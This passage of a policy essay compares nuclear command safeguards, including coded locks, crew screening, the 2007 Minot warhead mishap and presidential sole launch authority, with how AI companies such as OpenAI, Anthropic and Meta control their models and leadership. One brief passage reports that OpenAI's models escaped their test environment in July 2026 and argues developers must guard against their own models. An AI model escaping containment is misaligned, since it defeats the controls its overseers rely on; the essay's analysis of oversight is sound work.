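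Where the code was kept matters more than its digits. If Blair quotes the command's history fairly, the officers the lock was meant to restrain had the code beside them until 1977. Someone who knew only that the missiles had coded locks would have greatly overestimated how well the missiles were protected against their own crews.

### Screening the people

The Personnel Reliability Program screens Americans who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that command them or the special nuclear material used in them. It divides their jobs into "critical" and "controlled" positions, according to ClearanceJobs (2025). In Abrams's account, officials checked each candidate's background, medical records and personnel file, and interviewed the candidate about the programme. Commanders can later suspend or remove people for drug or alcohol misuse, mental illness, crime, security violations, unpaid debts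 or unexplained wealth, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Abrams obtained the Defense Department's figures for 1975 to 1990. They include these years:

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
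| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

By the end of 2016 the programme covered only 10,603 people, but the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate scheme that covered another 36,464.

Drug use accounted for about 30% of the removals between 1975 and 1990. Abrams credits most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. The programme caught 1,900 people during 1990, some of them for a poor attitude or a court martial, and nobody knows how many it missed. That figure therefore doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time.

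The screening certainly missed some unsuitable people. According to the official account, a technician on the submarine *Michigan* shot dead two crewmates and a shop clerk in January 1990 and then killed himself. He was certified to help carry out an order to fire the submarine's missiles. A lawyer for his family disputed the account of the killings. The Navy found that people had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Six months earlier, a technician in the same kind of job on another submarine from the same base had murdered an elderly couple, and a review of the records reportedly found no fault in the screening.

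Screening removes people whose problems are visible and whose colleagues report them, but it is much less effective against a calm, well-behaved officer with bad intentions. The rules Abrams examined also described screening as a peacetime programme that might be impractical to follow in a war, when its failures would matter most.

More checking didn't always help. According to GAO, two reviews in 2014 found that the reliability programmes were too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections had led units to focus more on passing them than on whether their people were reliable.

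### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

In the best-known American lapse in controlling nuclear weapons, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana on 30 August 2007 with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. None of the missiles should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. Nobody tried to launch them, but for about a day and a half nobody knew that the warheads had left their storage building.

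The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The missiles hang in groups of six on racks called pylons. Staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon from the one scheduled, and they updated the movement plan but not the worksheet the crews used. The pylon originally scheduled was still on the worksheet, and it still had its warheads.

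Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building should have first spent about 45 minutes checking every weapon, but another crew was already hitching up the trailer. That crew, the aircraft's ground chief and the bomber crew also failed to check properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the bomber crew inspected only one pylon, which happened to be the harmless one. The missiles then stood at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

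The four checks at Minot were not independent, because all four groups believed they were handling dummies. If each check had missed one error in 100 and the misses had been independent, all four would have failed together only once in 100 million times.

The checks had also weakened. Crews had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they were using a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors noticed none of this. The Board added that the Pentagon had received credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear work for at least a decade and had done little that lasted.

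The Board described the harm as damage to confidence and careers. The episode did not involve the locks or launch codes, but the service took it seriously. The Black Vault's *Bent Spear* records that the Air Force's civilian head and top general both resigned in June 2008, after this and other incidents.

### Britain trusts the crew

Britain has relied much more on its officers. Only the prime minister may order a nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025). But Britain's Trident missiles have no permissive action links, according to the UK Defence Journal, and carrying out a launch the prime minister has authorised depends on the Royal Navy's chain of command. In Feaver's terms, physical control is delegative, even though the political decision is centralised.

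Officers on the submarine check that the order is genuine, and a launch needs several people in different parts of the vessel to do their jobs. A captain therefore could not launch alone, but might be able to with a willing crew, since no code from London is needed. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports that the defence ministry defended its arrangements after the BBC said commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. The BBC had found that the Navy resisted coded locks in the 1960s, arguing that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders.

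A better argument than wounded pride for doing without a lock is that it could stop Britain from retaliating. Britain usually has one armed submarine on patrol, which is meant to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody in London can send a code. Britain has accepted a greater risk of unauthorised launch to be surer that it can retaliate. More surprisingly, Abrams reported in 1991 that Britain did not specially screen nuclear personnel beyond the usual tests of fitness for military service.

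### What outsiders could check

The British Parliament has asked about these arrangements and learned very little. In 1978 an MP asked whether British submarines had mechanisms to stop commanders firing on their own initiative. The defence secretary replied that the government was satisfied with its "existing stringent measures" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1978). When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1995 whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks, the minister answered, "We do not comment in detail" on such matters (Hansard, 1995). These assurances resemble an AI developer's promise that it controls its AI, and they gave the public nothing to check.

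The United States has released far more about its nuclear command than any other country, as Wellerstein (2019) notes in *NC3 Decision Making*. Its record looks worse than others partly because it is more public, which makes comparisons unfair. But much of the information came out late. Blair's account of the zeros appeared 27 years after the Air Force had fixed the problem. Congress, which is supposed to oversee the military on the public's behalf, received an answer in 2014 that Blair calls misleading because it described the newer panel without mentioning the 1977 change.

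The public heard about Minot within a week, but only because military officers told a newspaper. Even official inquiries can have a reason to play down bad findings. A later task force had instructions to examine nuclear controls in order to "sustain public confidence in the safe handling of DoD nuclear assets", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations*.

The work of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) comes closer to real assurance. Its auditors don't answer to the Pentagon, they can see classified documents, and they published a version of their 2017 report with the classified information removed. Readers still have to trust GAO, but they don't have to rely solely on what the Air Force says.

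There is no known case of an unauthorised nuclear launch. This is a large piece of evidence for outsiders, though it deserves less weight than people might think. If the chance of such a launch had been 3.6% every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without one. A clean record therefore rules out a very high yearly risk but can't show that the risk is tiny.

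### What carries over to an AI developer

Some of these methods would suit an AI company with little change. The people who run a model day to day needn't hold the key for copying or retraining its weights, just as Minuteman crews stopped holding the unlocking code in 1977. Staff could sign for the weights at every transfer, using a digital fingerprint in place of a serial number. A dangerous change could require approval from several people, and a single reviewer could block it, as one Minuteman crew could inhibit a launch. Inspectors could also watch whether staff follow procedures, since the checks required at Minot would have caught the mistake if staff had done them.

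Staff screening transfers less well from armed forces to AI companies. An armed force can test its members for drugs, read their medical files and court-martial them. A company has weaker powers, and an engineer who dislikes intrusive questions can leave for a competitor.

The comparison is weakest on theft, because nobody can copy a warhead. If one leaves storage, a careful count will show that it is missing. Once the Barksdale crew had found the six warheads, nobody had to wonder whether another six were somewhere else. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. A stolen weapon also keeps its permissive action link, but an unencrypted copy of the weights will run on any suitable computers, so the developer has to prevent the copying.

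A launch is also a rare and distinct act. No American crew has ever fired a nuclear missile in war, so the armed forces can require codes, keys and witnesses for a launch while barely disrupting their daily work. AI agents act far too often for any two people to approve everything they do, so a developer has to choose a few actions to protect in this way, such as exporting the weights, retraining a model or removing its safeguards.

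Changing a live system prompt probably belongs on that list too, which would cover the engineer who slants the election chatbot. But companies edit prompts all the time, and reviewers who approve harmless edits every day may stop checking properly, as the crews at Minot did. A reviewer might also see nothing wrong with a slightly slanted line about a candidate, which is harder to recognise than an unauthorised launch.

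Nuclear safeguards are also designed for dangers that come from accidents and from people. A warhead cannot search for the code that unlocks it, so the designers of permissive action links never had to plan for that. AI models can act without instructions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they got out of their test environment. An AI developer therefore needs protection against its models as well as its staff, and the nuclear record offers little help with protecting against models.

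## What restrains a leader who may lawfully order a launch?

The codes, locks and paired officers that guard American nuclear weapons are meant to stop anyone from firing them without the president's order. They don't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said this power made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

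### How one person came to hold the power

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on generals. In July 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and President Harry Truman gave no written approval. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and drafted the order, later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after the second bomb fell on Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

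For three years, the president's control over the use of nuclear weapons had no formal basis in policy, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history on the website The President and the Bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bombs in civilian custody and let the president decide when to hand any to the armed forces, but it didn't cover their use. In May 1948 the secretary of the army asked who could authorise an atomic attack, and the State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it. That September, a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, gave the decision to the president.

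Truman also kept nearly all the bombs out of military hands, because he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons.

Truman intended sole authority to make a launch less likely, but once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, officials defended it as a way to launch quickly.

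### What the law says

Wellerstein points out that no American statute sets a procedure for using nuclear weapons or specifies who may order it. The White House claimed in November 1950 that "by law, only the President" could authorise an atomic attack, but no such law existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) instead derives the authority from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. It adds that the president doesn't need the agreement of Congress or military advisers.

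Wellerstein considers the constitutional argument a later justification for an existing practice, and notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Whether Congress could limit the president's power to launch was still unresolved when the Senate held a hearing on it in 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

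The law of armed conflict limits what a leader may order. An attack must be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and lawyers review the prepared strike plans in advance. But in a nuclear war, the proportionality rule could still permit a huge number of civilian deaths. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be legal if it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver wasn't very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day, but he saw little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

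### From a decision to a launch

Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes the president and cases in which the president wakes the military. In the first, satellites and radar detect what looks like an attack, and commanders call the president and explain the options. A military aide, who is always nearby, carries a briefcase with a menu of prepared strikes. Knight-Boyle quotes experts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president can wait for the missiles to land, choose a prepared strike or ask planners for a new one. The president can also ignore every adviser on the call.

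Once the president has chosen a strike option and proved their identity, the Pentagon's command centre can send the order, a message of about 150 characters, within a minute. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after their crews receive it and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

If the president contacts the military first, there is no such deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, expects that officers would ask why the president wanted a strike, call in senior advisers and refuse an illegal order. He thinks it implausible, though theoretically possible, that they would simply comply. William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, gave a bleaker account in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), saying that the president can call the nuclear command directly and that "nobody has the right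 to countermand that decision". Both may be correct, since Kehler was describing what officers would probably do and Perry what they have the right to do.

Launch crews know too little to ask Kehler's questions. The codes show them that the order came through the proper channel, but not why the president gave it, whether an attack is under way or whether every adviser objected. The two-person rule therefore protects against a forged order or a rogue officer, but not against a foolish order from the president. A third or fourth officer comparing the same codes wouldn't know any more.

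A few refusals might not stop the launch either. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Abrams wrote in 1991 that any other crew could send a command to inhibit a launch, but according to Knight-Boyle, the votes of two crews are enough to launch even if the other six officers refuse.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training to be a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, but when a class discussed striking first, he noticed that nobody had explained the checks on the person who gave the order. After class he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*

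The instructor told Hering to put the question in writing. His letter, part of which he read to Radiolab decades later, was more careful than the famous version of the question. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but feared that he might someday have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order". He objected to blind faith in one man's judgement, which health, personality and politics could affect.

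By Hering's account, the Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation. Officers told him to have more faith in his leaders and that he had no need to know the answer. He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and he spent two years appealing. He lost his flight pay, his security clearance and a promotion to lieutenant colonel, and the Air Force finally made him retire. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army.

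General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, told the story differently. He wrote that Hering repeatedly promised to turn the key but added a condition each time, such as that he had to believe the order was legal or the launch was morally necessary. When Radiolab read this to Hering, he said it was false. Wellerstein had asked the Air Force for its side of the record but had not yet seen it.

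If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a good reason to remove Hering from missile duty. Launch crews have almost no information for judging an order, and an enemy who expected them to debate it might doubt that the United States would retaliate. But by his own account, Hering wanted assurance that somebody better informed would judge the order, not permission to judge it himself. The Air Force couldn't truthfully promise him that anyone had the right to overrule the president.

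### What Schlesinger and Milley did

At least two senior officials have reportedly tried to provide such a check themselves. By the summer of 1974 the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, and Nixon was drinking heavily. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, is said to have told the military to check with him before acting on certain orders from the president.

The accounts differ on what Schlesinger asked for. Slate says he reportedly asked officers to double-check any "unusual orders" with him. Knight-Boyle states as fact that they were to seek approval for a nuclear launch from Schlesinger or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger. No written instruction has become public, so outsiders can't tell which version is right or whether commanders would have followed the instruction.

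More is known about Mark Milley, because he testified to Congress about his actions. He was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later he called his Chinese counterpart to say the United States was not about to attack China. He also reviewed the launch procedures with officers at the Pentagon's command centre and reminded them that he was part of the process.

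Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote in *Peril*, published that September, that Milley had each officer confirm this aloud and considered it an oath. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports that Milley told Congress in a memo that month that he belonged to the "chain of communication". He did not claim a right to approve or block a launch.

A more dramatic story spread in April 2026, when Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. Newsweek found no evidence to corroborate it, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*

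An officer can ask to hear about a launch order without breaching the chain of command, but holding up a valid order until someone without authority over the president approves it is a breach. If commanders had waited for Kissinger's approval in 1974, they would have given him a veto that neither the law nor the president had granted. They would also have risked punishment, because disobeying a lawful order is punishable by up to five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime.

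A general who can quietly block a president's bad order can also block a good one, and Truman took control of the bomb because he didn't trust generals with it. Many people may be glad that Schlesinger and Milley were paying attention, but the public can't rely on a safeguard that depends on who holds the job and whether that person is willing to break the rules.

### When the leader is dead, unconscious or cut off

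Sole authority also creates key-person risk, the danger that an arrangement fails because the one person it depends on dies, leaves, is coerced or changes their mind. Governments have handled this risk partly by letting others act in the leader's place, which weakens the leader's control.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. Broader instructions in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they couldn't reach him or had no time to try. The authority still came from the president, but a commander had to decide whether the conditions had been met. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the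 president might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed them after every adviser at a meeting that October recommended it. The first documents proving that presidents had delegated launch authority in advance became public in 1998, about four decades after Eisenhower approved the practice. The last known formal delegation ended in 1992.

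In March 1981 a gunman shot Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan kept his presidential powers during surgery because nobody invoked the constitutional procedure for transferring them. The vice president, George H. W. Bush, was on a plane over Texas without a secure voice line. Hospital staff had cut off Reagan's clothes, and the FBI later recovered his nuclear code card from a hospital bin, according to Knight-Boyle.

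It was therefore unclear who could have responded to an attack in those first hours. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters, "I am in control here," and wrongly put himself next in line after the vice president. In the Situation Room, Haig and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, were arguing over the readiness of the nuclear forces. The public saw Haig's statement live but could not read a transcript of the argument until 2001, when Reagan's national security adviser published his tapes.

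In a failed three-day coup in August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its communications, including the link to his nuclear command case. They told the Soviet public that he was ill, though he was healthy, and that the vice president had taken over. Gorbachev was still the lawful president. The defence minister, who had joined the plot, and the chief of the general staff had the two other cases. Outsiders didn't know whether those two could have ordered a launch without him. As late as 2019, Wellerstein listed it as unknown whether Russia's president must be one of the two officials who approve a strike.

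Each new British prime minister writes identical sealed instructions, known as letters of last resort, to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander is to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and their chosen nuclear deputy. The letter can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to use their own judgement, among other options.

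The commander of a British nuclear submarine may have to act on a letter from a prime minister who has been dead for days. The commander must first infer from the lack of communication that nobody is left in charge. Officials destroy these letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The public knows that the letters exist but not what they contain, so voters can't tell whether their government has ordered retaliation or left the decision to a naval officer.

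### Who else must agree

In 2019, Wellerstein compared who can order a launch in the nine nuclear states. Much of the comparison rests on incomplete accounts, and a formal rule that names two people doesn't always mean that both decide.

| State | Who apparently has to agree to a launch | What is uncertain or weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Officers might disobey but have no formal veto |
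| Britain | Prime minister | The military is meant to have no discretion over the order |
| France | President and the head of the president's military staff, who each hold half of the codes | Whether the officer could start the process |
| Russia | Two of three: the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Whether the president must be one of the two |
| China | The heads of two committees | One person headed both in 2019 |
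| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister | Another minister fills the second role if the prime minister holds both posts |
| India | Prime minister | How the order reaches the forces |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, since 2010 | How the order reaches the forces |
| North Korea | Unknown | Whether it has formal procedures at all |

Israel's reported arrangement addresses the weakness in China's by bringing in another person when one politician holds both jobs. The Russian and French systems show that a nuclear state can involve a second official without giving up deterrence. But the Russian president appoints and can dismiss the other two holders, and the French officer works on the president's staff. If a second official would approve nine out of ten of a leader's bad orders, involving that official reduces the danger by only a tenth.

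### A second signature for American launches

Most American proposals would keep the president's power to respond to a nuclear attack and add a check on using nuclear weapons first. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require Congress to approve a first strike. Representative Scott Peters's bill, introduced that May, would have the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, unless an enemy is attacking, the defence secretary certify that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal.

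Wellerstein describes an alternative from Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter that would require the president's first two successors, usually the vice president and the House Speaker, to both agree to a launch. One advantage is that the president can't dismiss either of them. Most speakers also owe their position to the House and often belong to the other party.

The obvious objection to requiring a second signatory is that it could slow the response to incoming missiles, since that person might be asleep, dead or unable to agree with the president. Supporters reply that a first strike has no such deadline, and that the president could regain sole authority if the other signatories were out of reach. This fallback would also give an enemy less reason to kill a signatory to block retaliation.

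Perry would go further and phase out land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. The president could then rely on submarines and aircraft and wouldn't have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

The second main objection is that requiring consent for a launch would make an adversary doubt American threats. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, told Radiolab that she fears this, although she likes checks and balances. Wellerstein takes the objection seriously but notes that coded locks and two-person rules also complicate a launch, and that some commanders resisted such safeguards for the same reason. Countries that rely on American protection might still worry, because that protection includes the threat to use nuclear weapons first if an ally is losing a conventional war.

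Knight-Boyle also argues that a cabinet member's veto would give an unelected official power over the commander-in-chief, and that a president could choose someone compliant for the job. It can also be hard to distinguish a first strike from a response. According to Slate, legal scholars found no provision requiring a president to prove a claim that an attack was imminent. A president determined to strike could make that claim to avoid needing consent, unless the rules required the warning centres to confirm it.

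Congress might not always be more cautious than the president. Wellerstein cites an earlier analysis which found that its members have often been more warlike. He also doubts that Congress could ever agree to authorise a first strike, which would make the Markey–Lieu bill a ban in practice.

Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. Wellerstein thinks it dangerous to give the power to any one person. He asks people who count on officers to refuse a terrible order why they wouldn't make that veto official. The case for sole authority is fairly strong when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker when the president has hours or days to consider striking first. Requiring a second signature for those slower decisions seems worth the added complication, provided the president can't choose or dismiss the signer.

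### What a president has that a chief executive lacks

Nuclear safeguards below the president don't restrain the president, but other institutions do to some extent. Voters choose presidents and can remove them after four years. Courts can rule against them, and Congress can impeach them. None of these checks would stop a launch order within ten minutes, but they give the public a reason to accept that a president, rather than a general, makes the decision.

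The chief executive of an AI company has a much weaker claim to that kind of trust than an elected president. The law applies to executives too, and a board can usually dismiss them, but the people who bear the risk did not elect them. A company that copied the nuclear launch system would protect itself fairly well against rogue employees, but it would give an unelected chief executive as much freedom to act as a president has.

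AI companies have an advantage over nuclear states because few of their most dangerous decisions have to be made in ten minutes. Retraining a model or removing its safeguards usually takes long enough for somebody else to review the decision. A company could therefore require the consent of a person whom the chief executive can't appoint, dismiss or overrule, and lack of time would rarely be a good reason not to.

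## Who takes over an AI company's models when its leaders leave or it fails?

OpenAI's board had the power to overrule the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 it used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. Four days later, the company agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him.

### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI started as a non-profit. Its board controlled the subsidiary that built and sold its models, and the directors' legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors had put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no vote on who sat on the board.

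On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models on its own servers and had a licence to use them. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company collapsed. If the directors had held out, they might have kept the weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to use them, while Microsoft carried on the same work under an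 ordinary corporate board.

Outsiders still disagree about why the board acted. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, think safety was apparently part of the reason. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale that instead blamed a breakdown in trust. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Musk lost in May 2026, that Altman had misled them.

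Anyone who had read only OpenAI's legal documents in October 2023 would have badly misjudged who could overrule whom, though this is only one case, and the directors weakened their own position by explaining so little.

Staff would lose much of this power if AI did most of the engineering. A board could then dismiss a chief executive more easily, but only if the board controlled the AI, because a chief executive who controlled it could lock the directors out.

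Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later wrote about self-regulation in The Economist. In a passage quoted by TIME, they praised some companies' genuine efforts but argued that without outside oversight such efforts "will end up unenforceable", especially when so much profit is at stake.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five independent people with no financial interest in the company, whose role is to help keep it to its mission. Owners of the ordinary shares sold to the public can vote on the other three seats, but the seven founders jointly hold a single share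 with 50.1% of that vote.

A majority of the founders decides how to use the special share. If they can't form a majority, its votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share gives no right to profits, and a founder could give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in how to vote it. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

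According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

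The trust has no direct power to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose and remove directors. The directors supervise management, but Frazier had not seen an explicit rule requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board. An outsider therefore can't tell from the published rules who would make the final decision.

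The trust does get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, according to an early description, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The post by loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose, but doesn't let them veto the action.

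The trust can even lose its majority on the board. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. According to loops, the charter in force early that month let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. One empty seat therefore gave him the deciding vote on most matters.

Employees can also restrain the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's nomination of a "designated" director, one of the trust's four, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct. The committee can then put the decision to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

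OpenAI's employees overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given its employees a limited version of that power in writing. Voting is a more orderly way to check a board than threatening to quit. But employees who own shares stand to gain from the company's profits, and if AI replaced most of them, a few dozen people might hold the deciding votes.

It is unclear who could abolish the trust. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust and remove its directors. The charter contained no such mechanism in early October, so loops presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, whose job is to keep the company to its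 mission.

### After Anthropic's founders go

A founder leaves the group that holds the special share by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), another Reuters report. Lichtenberg writes that the share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days. In the Reuters report, the count includes the founders "or their successors". If that is right, the group could keep control after the founders have left.

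Once the special share has gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one year's election gets only about a third of the seats. It also makes bad directors harder to remove quickly. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission gets hold of the trust's share. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions about its public purpose.

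The trust has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so whether this reassures outsiders depends on which they want.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors do this. A user whom Claude harmed might have other legal claims, but could not sue to make the directors give more weight to the public. The duty mostly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to make other directors do so.

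### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Fried and Reiter describe the foundation's directors as self-appointed, and in May 2026 all but one of them also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Stokel-Walker reports that under a written agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

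On paper, this arrangement is stronger than anything Anthropic has published about releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee must also learn about problems in time to act, and in 2026 warnings inside OpenAI did not always reach the people who needed them.

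Power over releases would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the models were still in internal tests. Fried and Reiter describe the committee's power more broadly, as a right to block any company action relating to safety and security. If they are right, the power should cover internal deployment too.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's agreement with California involves a party outside the company, so OpenAI can't rewrite it alone. California's attorney general supervises charities in the state and answers to its voters. A later attorney general might enforce the agreement less eagerly or agree to loosen it, but the public would have some say in who held the office.

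### When one founder has the votes

Control is much simpler at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of the company, but his shares carry extra votes, which give him a majority of the votes. He can choose every director and is also the chief executive. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power with him, according to Ya Libnan.

When Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012, it warned investors that if Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a person or entity he had chosen. In 2016 its directors proposed converting his special shares into ordinary ones if he stopped leading the company, but they dropped the proposal the next year, along with the share plan it was part of.

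| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share decides the other three | The foundation chooses all of them | Zuckerberg |
| Who chooses the people who choose | Trustees choose their successors | Foundation directors choose their successors | Nobody |
| Who can stop a release | Management, with no published rule that sends the decision to the board | The chief executive or the foundation's safety committee | Management under Zuckerberg |
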